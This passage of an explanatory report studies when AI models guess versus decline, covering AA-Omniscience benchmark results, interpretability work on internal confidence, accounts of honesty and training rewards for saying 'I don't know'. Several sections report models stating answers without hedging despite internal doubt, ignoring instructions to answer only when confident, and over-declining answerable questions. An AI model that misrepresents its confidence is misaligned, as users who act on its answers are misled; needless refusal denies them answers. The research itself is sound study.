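Much of the evidence that stronger models decline less comes from comparing two or three models at a time, and most of those models are now old. AA-Omniscience allows a broader check because Artificial Analysis has run it on more than 200 models since November 2025. The results vary by developer. Anthropic's leading models have tended to decline less as they improved, OpenAI's have sometimes declined more and sometimes less, and Google's newest models decline far more than their predecessors.

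### What AA-Omniscience measures

The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and discard ambiguous ones. They tested models from many companies on the questions to make sure the questions were hard enough. One example asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Models can't search the web during the test, so they have to remember the answer, guess or decline. Fewer than 2% of the questions are about facts that first became public in 2025, so newer models gain little from more recent training text.

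The test measures declining much better than hedging. It asks for only the answer, which leaves hardly any room for a phrase such as "it may be", and its instructions encourage declining. Another language model grades the responses, and one of its worked examples is lenient about hedging: a response that admits ignorance but names two possible people counts as not attempted.

Answers can also be partly right, such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8. The published rates don't separate these from declined questions, so the tables below combine the two and somewhat overstate how often models decline.

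In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones, and added new ones. All results up to September 2026 come from the original version, so they are not directly comparable with scores from version 1.1.

### How the leading models have changed

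The first results, in November 2025, seemed to confirm that stronger models guess more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of only 16% but the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. (Jackson and colleagues give 26% in their paper but 28% in their announcement.) GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all the questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

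Error rates like these can be calculated from the published figures. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly (57 minus 20). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, which here is 37 out of 43, or 86%. When they report the hallucination rate instead of the net score, the error rate is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right.

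The next table applies this arithmetic to models from three companies, oldest first. Most of the figures come from results that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026. For models with several effort settings, the table uses the highest one they tested.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
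| o1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
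| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

OpenAI's early models fit the original worry well. From GPT-4o to o3, the share of questions the models declined or partly answered fell from 50% to 8%, while the error rate rose from 30% to 54%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave about 4 more right answers than o1 and 8 more wrong ones. The same pattern had also appeared on OpenAI's own PersonQA test, so it wasn't limited to one test.

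The trend breaks after o3. GPT-5.1 declined to answer nearly three times as often as GPT-5 and made a third fewer errors, but it also gave about 3 fewer right answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.2 went back to answering almost everything. OpenAI's small models had shifted between declining more and declining less in much the same way on SimpleQA. GPT-5.5 declined even less than GPT-5.2, but made fewer errors because it answered many more questions correctly.

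The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest counterexample. Accuracy barely moved, errors fell by 18 percentage points, and declined or partly right answers rose by 18. If the two models knew about the same amount, Google removed nearly half of the errors while losing almost no right answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put the drop in hallucination rate at 38 points. The table shows 41 because the earlier model's published rate has since risen from 88% to 91%.

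Anthropic's models come closest to a steady fall in how often they decline to answer. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, the share of questions declined or partly answered fell from 33% to 9%, and the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. Yet Fable 5.1 made fewer errors than any of the three Opus models, since it also answered about 31 more questions per hundred correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus. In Anthropic's own tests, however, Mythos 5.1 made more errors than its predecessor.

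A low hallucination rate can also come with low accuracy. In April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, 17%. Its accuracy was at most about 32%, because a higher figure would have put it among the top three on net score. It left more than half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. The older Grok 4 was more accurate, at 41%, but had a hallucination rate of 64%.

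The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell again later in 2026. Jackson and colleagues reported a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, the third-best figure at the time, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore no more than about 60%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%. In August, Artificial Analysis had upgraded the models that grade its tests, but it describes the resulting increase in scores as slight (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so better grading is unlikely to explain much of the change.

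### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

On version 1.1, two of the strongest model families behave very differently. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, and it declines or gives partly right answers on only about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 out of the 21% it doesn't get fully right), although the published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

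Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to selected users in September 2026, has a hallucination rate of 4%. The rankings on Artificial Analysis also set an upper limit on its accuracy. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places for net score, and the lowest of them has 64, so Argon can't have more than that. If A is Argon's accuracy in percent, its error rate is 0.04 × (100 − A), and

A − 0.04 × (100 − A) ≤ 64

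1.04 × A ≤ 68

A ≤ 65, or 66 at most after allowing for rounding

Argon therefore gets at least 13 fewer questions per hundred right than Fable 5.2, and it declines or only partly answers about a third or more of the questions. But however low its accuracy is, it is wrong on at most about 4% of the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's error rate.

Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon, which Google had not released when it was tested, had the lowest hallucination rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. Argon's upper limit also applies to Carbon, so Carbon's accuracy is between 45% and about 65%.

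| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy is 65% | 65% | 1.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy is 45% | 45% | 2.3% | 52.7% |

If each wrong answer subtracts L points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L, while Carbon scores 65 − 1.5L in its better case and 45 − 2.3L in its worse one. The two models tie at about L = 1.3 in the better case and L = 3.5 in the worse one. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable 5.2 is better if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good.

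The new questions alone can't explain Google's improvement. Argon came out before version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis had already credited its gains partly to fewer hallucinations in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Although the two versions aren't comparable, the fall from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Argon is too large to come mainly from the change in questions. Google seems to have made a deliberate change, but the scores don't show whether it changed the reward in training, the training examples or something else.

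### Model size

Larger models know more, but they aren't consistently better or worse at declining to answer. Among models with publicly available weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but hallucination rate didn't consistently fall. Similarly, in AbstentionBench, size made little difference to how often the Llama 3.1 models abstained.

Comparing models within one family removes many of the other differences between them. The March 2026 results include seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

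| Qwen3.5 model, by total parameters | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 18% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 8% |

Larger versions decline less here, with one small exception. But beyond 4 billion parameters, errors also fall slightly, so right answers increase by more than declined questions decrease. When reasoning is off, the link between size and declining disappears among the four largest versions. The 27-billion-parameter version declines or partly answers 22% of the questions, the 35-billion version 7%, the 122-billion version 9% and the 397-billion version 15%.

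Meta's Llama 3.1 models show no steady trend either. In March, Jackson and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 42% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 75% for the one with 70 billion. The largest, with 405 billion, had a rate of 51% when the benchmark came out.

In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily mean that it recognizes gaps in its knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the grader also counts an empty response as not attempted. Another small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, hardly ever declined. In March it got 8% of the questions right and 91% wrong.

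### Price

Companies usually sell several models at once and charge more for the larger ones. The next table compares models of the same generation, from cheapest to most expensive. The Claude models had reasoning switched on, and the GPT-5 models ran at medium effort.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 32% | 36% |
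| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The most expensive model in each group declines to answer least often and makes more errors than the cheapest one. The Tow Center found much the same pattern in paid search tools, but these results don't involve search systems or subscription tiers.

The additional answers were more often right for the Claude models than for the GPT-5 models. Moving from Haiku to Opus adds about 28 right answers and 11 wrong ones per hundred questions, so around 72% of the additional answers are right. Moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 adds about 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, Opus is clearly better than Haiku, while GPT-5 is only slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

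Across all the models in the original study, Jackson and colleagues found that those with higher net scores tended to cost more to run. But Claude 4.5 Haiku had a higher net score than both GPT-5 at its high setting and Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese model, although the two cost substantially more.

Gemini 4 Argon is a newer exception to the idea that cheaper models decline more because they know less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists a price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, after a 50% launch discount. That is a quarter of Fable 5.2's price, or half once the discount ends. Argon knows less than Fable 5.2, or at least gives fewer right answers. But it declines more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older and less capable model that scored 30 on the general Intelligence Index to Argon's 53.

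### General ability

A model can be good at coding or mathematics but poor at recognizing what it doesn't know. In the original study, Jackson and colleagues found that overall ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the leaders on most general tests, did better on AA-Omniscience than several stronger models.

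That comparison used an Intelligence Index that didn't yet include AA-Omniscience. Later editions include it, so hallucinating less raises a model's general ability score. Charts that plot the current index against AA-Omniscience are therefore partly circular and tend to make capable models look more reliable than an independent measure of ability would.

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience itself is a narrower measure of capability, but it is available for nearly every model. The March results include about 250 models and settings, with a median hallucination rate of about 82%. Among the 15 with at least 40% accuracy, the median was 76%. The most accurate models therefore did not guess more often than the rest when they didn't know the answer.

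The rates for those 15 ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. The differences were large even among models with similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the questions correctly and 42% incorrectly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% correctly and 22% incorrectly. Both are Google models, so even a model's developer is not a good guide to how often it declines.

### Paying for more reasoning

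Claude Fable 5.2 gave slightly more right answers as effort rose across its top three settings, without making more errors. That was unusual by the standards of early 2026. In the March results, Jackson and colleagues listed 11 models at two or more levels of reasoning effort. Between the second-highest level and the highest, errors rose by 2 to 8 points for nine of them, hardly changed for GPT-5, and fell by 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

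| Model and change in effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | 38% to 44% | 38% to 45% | 25% to 11% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium to high | 22% to 24% | 33% to 41% | 45% to 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low to high | 16% to 22% | 66% to 72% | 18% to 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low to high | 47% to 56% | 45% to 40% | 8% to 4% |

For GPT-5 mini, about 18% of the additional answers were right. A user who paid for the higher setting got about 2 more right answers per hundred questions and 8 more wrong ones. More time to reason may help a model find a plausible answer even when it lacks good evidence, though these results can't show whether that is the cause.

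Switching reasoning on in the first place often had the opposite effect. GPT-5.1 was wrong on 64% of the questions without reasoning and 32% at its high reasoning setting, while the share it declined or partly answered rose from 7% to 30%. Claude Opus 4.6's errors also fell, from 42% without reasoning to 33% at maximum effort. But for Kimi K2.5, reasoning raised accuracy from 23% to 34% and errors from 37% to 42%. For GLM-4.6, it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and errors by 17.

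These comparisons complicate AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning models abstain less than the chat models they were built from. Turning on reasoning in a finished product differs from training a model to reason, and a developer can train the reasoning mode to decline when its answer is uncertain. The large differences between companies suggest that some trained for this far more than others.

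Results from later in 2026 give less reason to worry that extra effort adds errors, but they show little benefit from it. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its high setting and 43 at extra high. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate stays between about 57% and 59% across its top three settings. A customer who pays for maximum instead of high effort gets about 2 more right answers per hundred questions, but the model is still about as likely to guess when it doesn't know.

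## Whether models know they are guessing, and what that means for honesty

There are two kinds of confident error, and counts of right and wrong answers can't distinguish them. In the first, nothing inside the model indicates that the answer is doubtful, so the model is only mistaken. In the second, something inside the model does indicate doubt, but the model states the answer without hedging, which misrepresents how sure it is. Anthropic's testers reported errors of the second kind in Claude Opus 5.

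To study the difference, researchers estimate a model's confidence from its probabilities or its internal activity, and compare that with what the model writes.

### Predicting which answers are right

Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They mostly used four pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, all far weaker than today's leading models.

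In one study, models answered questions and then judged whether their own answers were true or false. The probability a model gave to "true" served as its estimate that the answer was right. Without examples to follow, the estimates usually stayed near 50%. With examples, they became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size.

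They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question they collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of 67%. They scored the estimates by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher estimate than one it can't. Random estimates score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

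| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The models' ability to predict their own results carried over only partly to new tasks, though larger models did better. The models might also have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones they themselves would fail. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two similarly capable models pretrained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's, so they had at least a little knowledge specific to themselves.

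When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the largest of these early models chose it too rarely.

### Whether confidence affects declining

A signal that researchers can read may not affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its behavior. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and asked GPT-4o each one twice. The first time, the model had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. The second time, it could decline by picking a fifth option. They told the model that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did.

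GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence cut the chance of declining by about 12 points. Question difficulty had roughly a tenth as much influence.

But GPT-4o didn't use this information well when deciding which questions to answer. It got 64% right when it had to answer every question, and only 69% of those it chose to answer when it could decline. Its first-round confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so the 43% of answers it was most confident in should have been at least 80% right. It must have declined many questions it could answer, while attempting many others that it was likely to get wrong.

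To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged that activity over 25 questions it had answered confidently and over 25 it had answered hesitantly, and took the difference between the two averages. Then they added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions at the lowest confidence they could produce and 7% at the highest.

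About half of the extra answers were right, so the intervention mainly changed how readily Gemma answered. It may not have acted on confidence alone, because Kumaran and colleagues picked the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining. A general tendency to decline was therefore probably part of the signal.

### Reasoning that recognizes a flaw and an answer that ignores it

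Models that write out their reasoning offer more direct evidence, because doubt can appear in the text. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models mathematics problems with no solution, some of which lacked a necessary figure, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

The models declined to answer 17% to 54% of the problems. In one type of failure, a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In the other, it kept reasoning until it hit a 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing more than once that the problem might lack information.

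The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run to the limit, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted, as it could in a notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained correctly. But that question reveals that the problem has no answer, so a correct explanation is poor evidence that a model had already recognized the flaw.

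Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a problem had a solution. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. They monitored this activity and intervened when it indicated that a problem was unsolvable. The models now declined 61% to 78% of unsolvable problems, and their accuracy on solvable ones fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

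The probe is not enough to justify the phrase "err knowingly" in the title. A probe may detect information the model never uses, and late in the reasoning it may only be detecting doubts the model has already written down. The phrase fits best when the model writes in its reasoning that something is missing but answers anyway.

Preference training can't be the only reason models don't express doubt, because models without it do the same. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had no such training. The largest version gave invented history a much lower probability than familiar material, but it expressed no more uncertainty on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. It continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". The test of expressed doubt used only 30 questions in English, so it could have missed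 a small difference.

### How the decision to answer forms

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced the decision to answer or abstain through the layers of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that nobody can answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed. Each set also included answerable questions.

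Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 words that typically open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They defined a margin:

margin = highest score of a word that starts an answer − highest score of a word that starts an abstention

If the best answering word scores 14 and the best abstaining word scores 11, the margin is 3 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

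The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some degree. But it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, an error Nguyen and colleagues call false commitment. The opposite error, false abstention, is declining to answer a question that has an answer.

The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components that mattered. They gave each candidate component an adjustable setting between off and on, and tuned all the settings together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every setting towards on, and in a separate run towards off. The components whose settings withstood the push made up a median of 5% of the model. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that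 promote abstention in later ones, often too late to reverse the decision.

Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut false commitment from 30% to 20% but raised false abstention from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. Both changes mostly shifted how willing the models were to answer, without making them better at choosing when to answer.

Surprisingly, removing the answering components made the models answer more often. Nearly 32% of all decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3% switched the other way. So besides pushing the models to answer, these components also seem to carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

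The model loses some of that information when it adds the components together. A small classifier that used the components separately made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin, and reduced false abstention from 32% to 13%.

The study included a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. AUROC here measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

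| Family, smaller to larger model | AUROC | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 to 9 billion parameters | 0.76 to 0.82 | 34% to 11% | 27% to 45% |
| Gemma 3, 4 to 12 billion | 0.75 to 0.88 | 41% to 26% | 25% to 16% |
| Llama 3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.72 to 0.81 | 32% to 21% | 39% to 46% |
| Ministral 3, 3 to 14 billion | 0.82 to 0.88 | 24% to 36% | 29% to 9% |
| Phi-4, 4 to 14 billion | 0.81 to 0.86 | 32% to 16% | 21% to 37% |

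In every family, the larger model was better at separating questions it should answer from those it should decline, but only the larger Gemma model made fewer errors on both. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models declined more questions of both kinds, and the larger Ministral declined fewer of both. Size seems to have improved the information available to the models, while something else, perhaps their later training, determined how readily they answered. In Liu and colleagues' study, the larger model in each of two families also declined more unsolvable problems than the smaller one. Neither study included a leading commercial model.

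### Errors that look like knowledge

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, which Nguyen and colleagues did not. These are the errors that benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience count. The study found that some of them look like real knowledge in the model's internal states.

Researchers gave two small models 12,293 unfinished statements of fact. A model that has learned little about a Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess with hardly any connection to the name. If a model completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the answer is wrong but based on a strong association, since Obama lived and worked there for years.

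To sort errors into these two types, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as a false association. False associations made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors.

Methods that look for errors in a model's internal activity detected the unconnected guesses well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama. For false associations, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than chance. Models trained to decline did so for 82% of the unconnected guesses but only 33% of the false associations.

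False associations made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular, measured by Wikipedia page views. If models that know more make errors about obscure subjects in the way these small models did about famous ones, a growing share of their errors will come with no internal sign of doubt. Results from two small models can't establish that, but they are a reason to doubt that the strongest models would avoid most errors by better expressing the doubt they already have.

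### What honesty requires

On a narrow definition, honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false. In OpenAI's birthday example, a model that replies "September 10" while assigning that date a probability of 1 in 365 fails this standard, because its answer is almost certainly false by its own estimate. But an unhedged answer to which the model assigns a 60% probability would meet the standard.

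On a broader account, honesty also requires a speaker to convey confidence accurately. Kadavath and colleagues take this view, and use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. By this standard, a plain answer given at 60% confidence is misleading, because readers take plain wording as a sign of confidence. A model that says "I'm not sure" about answers it almost always gets right also misreports its confidence.

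However, what an unhedged answer conveys depends on the setting. A student who guesses in an exam with no penalty for errors is not lying to the examiner, and neither is a model that guesses after being told to answer every question. An answer does imply confidence in the AA-Omniscience benchmark, where the instructions are to answer only if confident. It also implies confidence when someone asks a chatbot for a fact and plans to act on it, even without an explicit instruction.

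Some people object that terms like "know" and "honest" don't fit a system without beliefs. A model assigns probabilities to words, and these don't translate neatly into confidence in a fact. For example, "Washington" may have a low probability only because the answer could equally well begin with "George Washington". On this view, a chatbot can't be dishonest, but a company can mislead people by selling one that sounds surer than its record justifies.

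Kumaran and colleagues' results weaken this objection. GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher when it was right and predicted whether it would answer, and changing Gemma's internal activity changed its decisions. In those respects, the confidence signal functions as a belief does in a person. The researchers claim only that the models function this way, which leaves open whether the models believe anything in the ordinary sense.

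Under both the narrow and broad accounts, a false association is a less serious failure of honesty than a guess. If a model's wrong answer about Obama's birthplace looks the same internally as its right answers, the model has no doubt to report. "Mistaken" describes that error better than "dishonest", even though the error may harm the user just as much.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, is close to the broader account. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to mislead people, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. The models should also be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and clarify uncertainty whenever needed.

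A rule on medical advice gives the example of a user who reports getting dizzy after standing up too quickly. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule because it presents the diagnosis as certain. A reply that describes orthostatic hypotension as the typical cause, mentions that there are many others, and suggests when to see a doctor follows the rule.

Developers and users can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. The document also allows a model to invent statistics for a satirical article, because a user who asks for that doesn't expect the truth. A guess in an exam is excusable for the same reason.

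OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI calls the Spec partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was still some way from meeting that target, since it answered almost every question on AA-Omniscience despite the test's instructions.

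### How wording affects reliance

Accurate signals of doubt help only if people respond to them. Participants in the capital cities game described earlier did respond, but they saw only an answer's opening words and had little other information. In a real conversation, the rest of the answer and the user's own knowledge probably reduce the effect of a single phrase.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied expressions of confidence in seven languages. They argue that people's understanding of hedges is vague and varies between languages, so a phrase such as "probably" doesn't correspond to one percentage.

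They also compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, confidence expressed in words, and confidence stated as a number. A user who asks a chatbot for a percentage may therefore get the least reliable of the four estimates, even though it looks precise.

### Rarer errors and less checking

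As a model improves, its users have less reason to check its answers, and its remaining errors are probably harder for them to spot. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of any size could more easily classify answers as right or wrong when the answers came from smaller models.

An invented example shows how more errors could go undetected as a model improves. Suppose the burden of checking an answer is a tenth as large as the harm from an undetected error, and a check catches nine errors out of ten. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 11%. The table gives the results for 100 answers, counting the harm from one undetected error as 1.

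| Model | What the user checks | Undetected errors | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 errors, no hedging | Everything | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 errors, no hedging | Nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 errors, 6 of them among 20 hedged answers | The hedged answers | 2.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

More errors get past the user of the better model, but that user is still better off, having avoided 100 checks.

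The calculation assumes that users know the error rate and suffer the harm themselves. A lawyer who stops checking saves time, but the mistake may harm the client. A user who has seen fifty good answers in a row may think the error rate is 1% when it is 8%, or even higher on the kind of question they are about to ask.

Hedging is still useful in the example even when errors are rare. It cuts the total cost by over 40% compared with the same model without hedges, because the user checks only the 20 answers most likely to be wrong. This only works if the model hedges the right answers. If it hedged 20 at random, they would contain only one or two of the eight errors, and checking them would cost more than it saved.

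## Whether changed incentives can restore well-judged declining

If bad incentives make models guess, better incentives should reduce guessing without losing many right answers. Researchers have tried changing benchmark scoring, the penalties described in the prompt, and the rewards used in training. They have also tried filtering a model's answers without changing the model.

### Penalties in benchmarks and prompts

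OpenAI wants the makers of widely used benchmarks to penalize confident errors more than expressions of doubt, and to give partial credit when doubt is appropriate. *KGHaluBench* already gives such credit. Each question asks for three facts about a person or thing, and each correct fact earns a point. Declining earns one point, and describing the wrong person or thing earns none. Answering is therefore the better choice when the expected number of correct facts is more than one. The incentive to decline is mild, since a response with one true fact and two false ones scores the same as "I don't know".

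Nobody appears to have measured whether developers build different models when a benchmark changes its scoring. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that apply the penalty to the model directly.

The easiest way to change a model's incentives is through the prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, trivia questions with a required confidence of 65% or 85%. The model could answer briefly or decline. It answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. If it had kept to the thresholds, at most 35% of its answers should have been wrong at the 65% threshold, and at most 15% at the 85% threshold.

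Training a model on stated penalties doesn't necessarily help. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) picked a random threshold t for each mathematics problem, told the model the threshold, and deducted t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 9 points at a threshold of 90%. The model declined about equally often at every threshold, when it should have learned to answer freely at low thresholds and rarely at high ones. It declined too often even at zero, where errors carried no penalty. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

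### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

A fixed penalty for wrong answers has worked better. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 for declining as well as for a wrong answer.

Unlike the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward favors declining over a wrong answer when none of a model's attempts at a question is right. But if one of the attempts is right, it favors that one, so it also discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

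The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the averages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
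| **With documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

This is strong evidence for the incentive explanation, because the two trained versions differ only in their reward, and one almost never declines while the other declines more than a third of the questions. The loss of right answers also seems tolerable. With documents, the three-level reward gave about 8 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 29 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if an error does at least about 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

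The model also seems to have declined the right questions. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong. On school mathematics, which was not part of its training, it declined under 3% of the problems and got 85% right. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it has failed, declined 91% of the same problems, although the untrained model could solve 83% of them.

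Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, but the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that a leading model can also make far fewer errors with almost no loss of accuracy. Google has not explained how it reduced the errors.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

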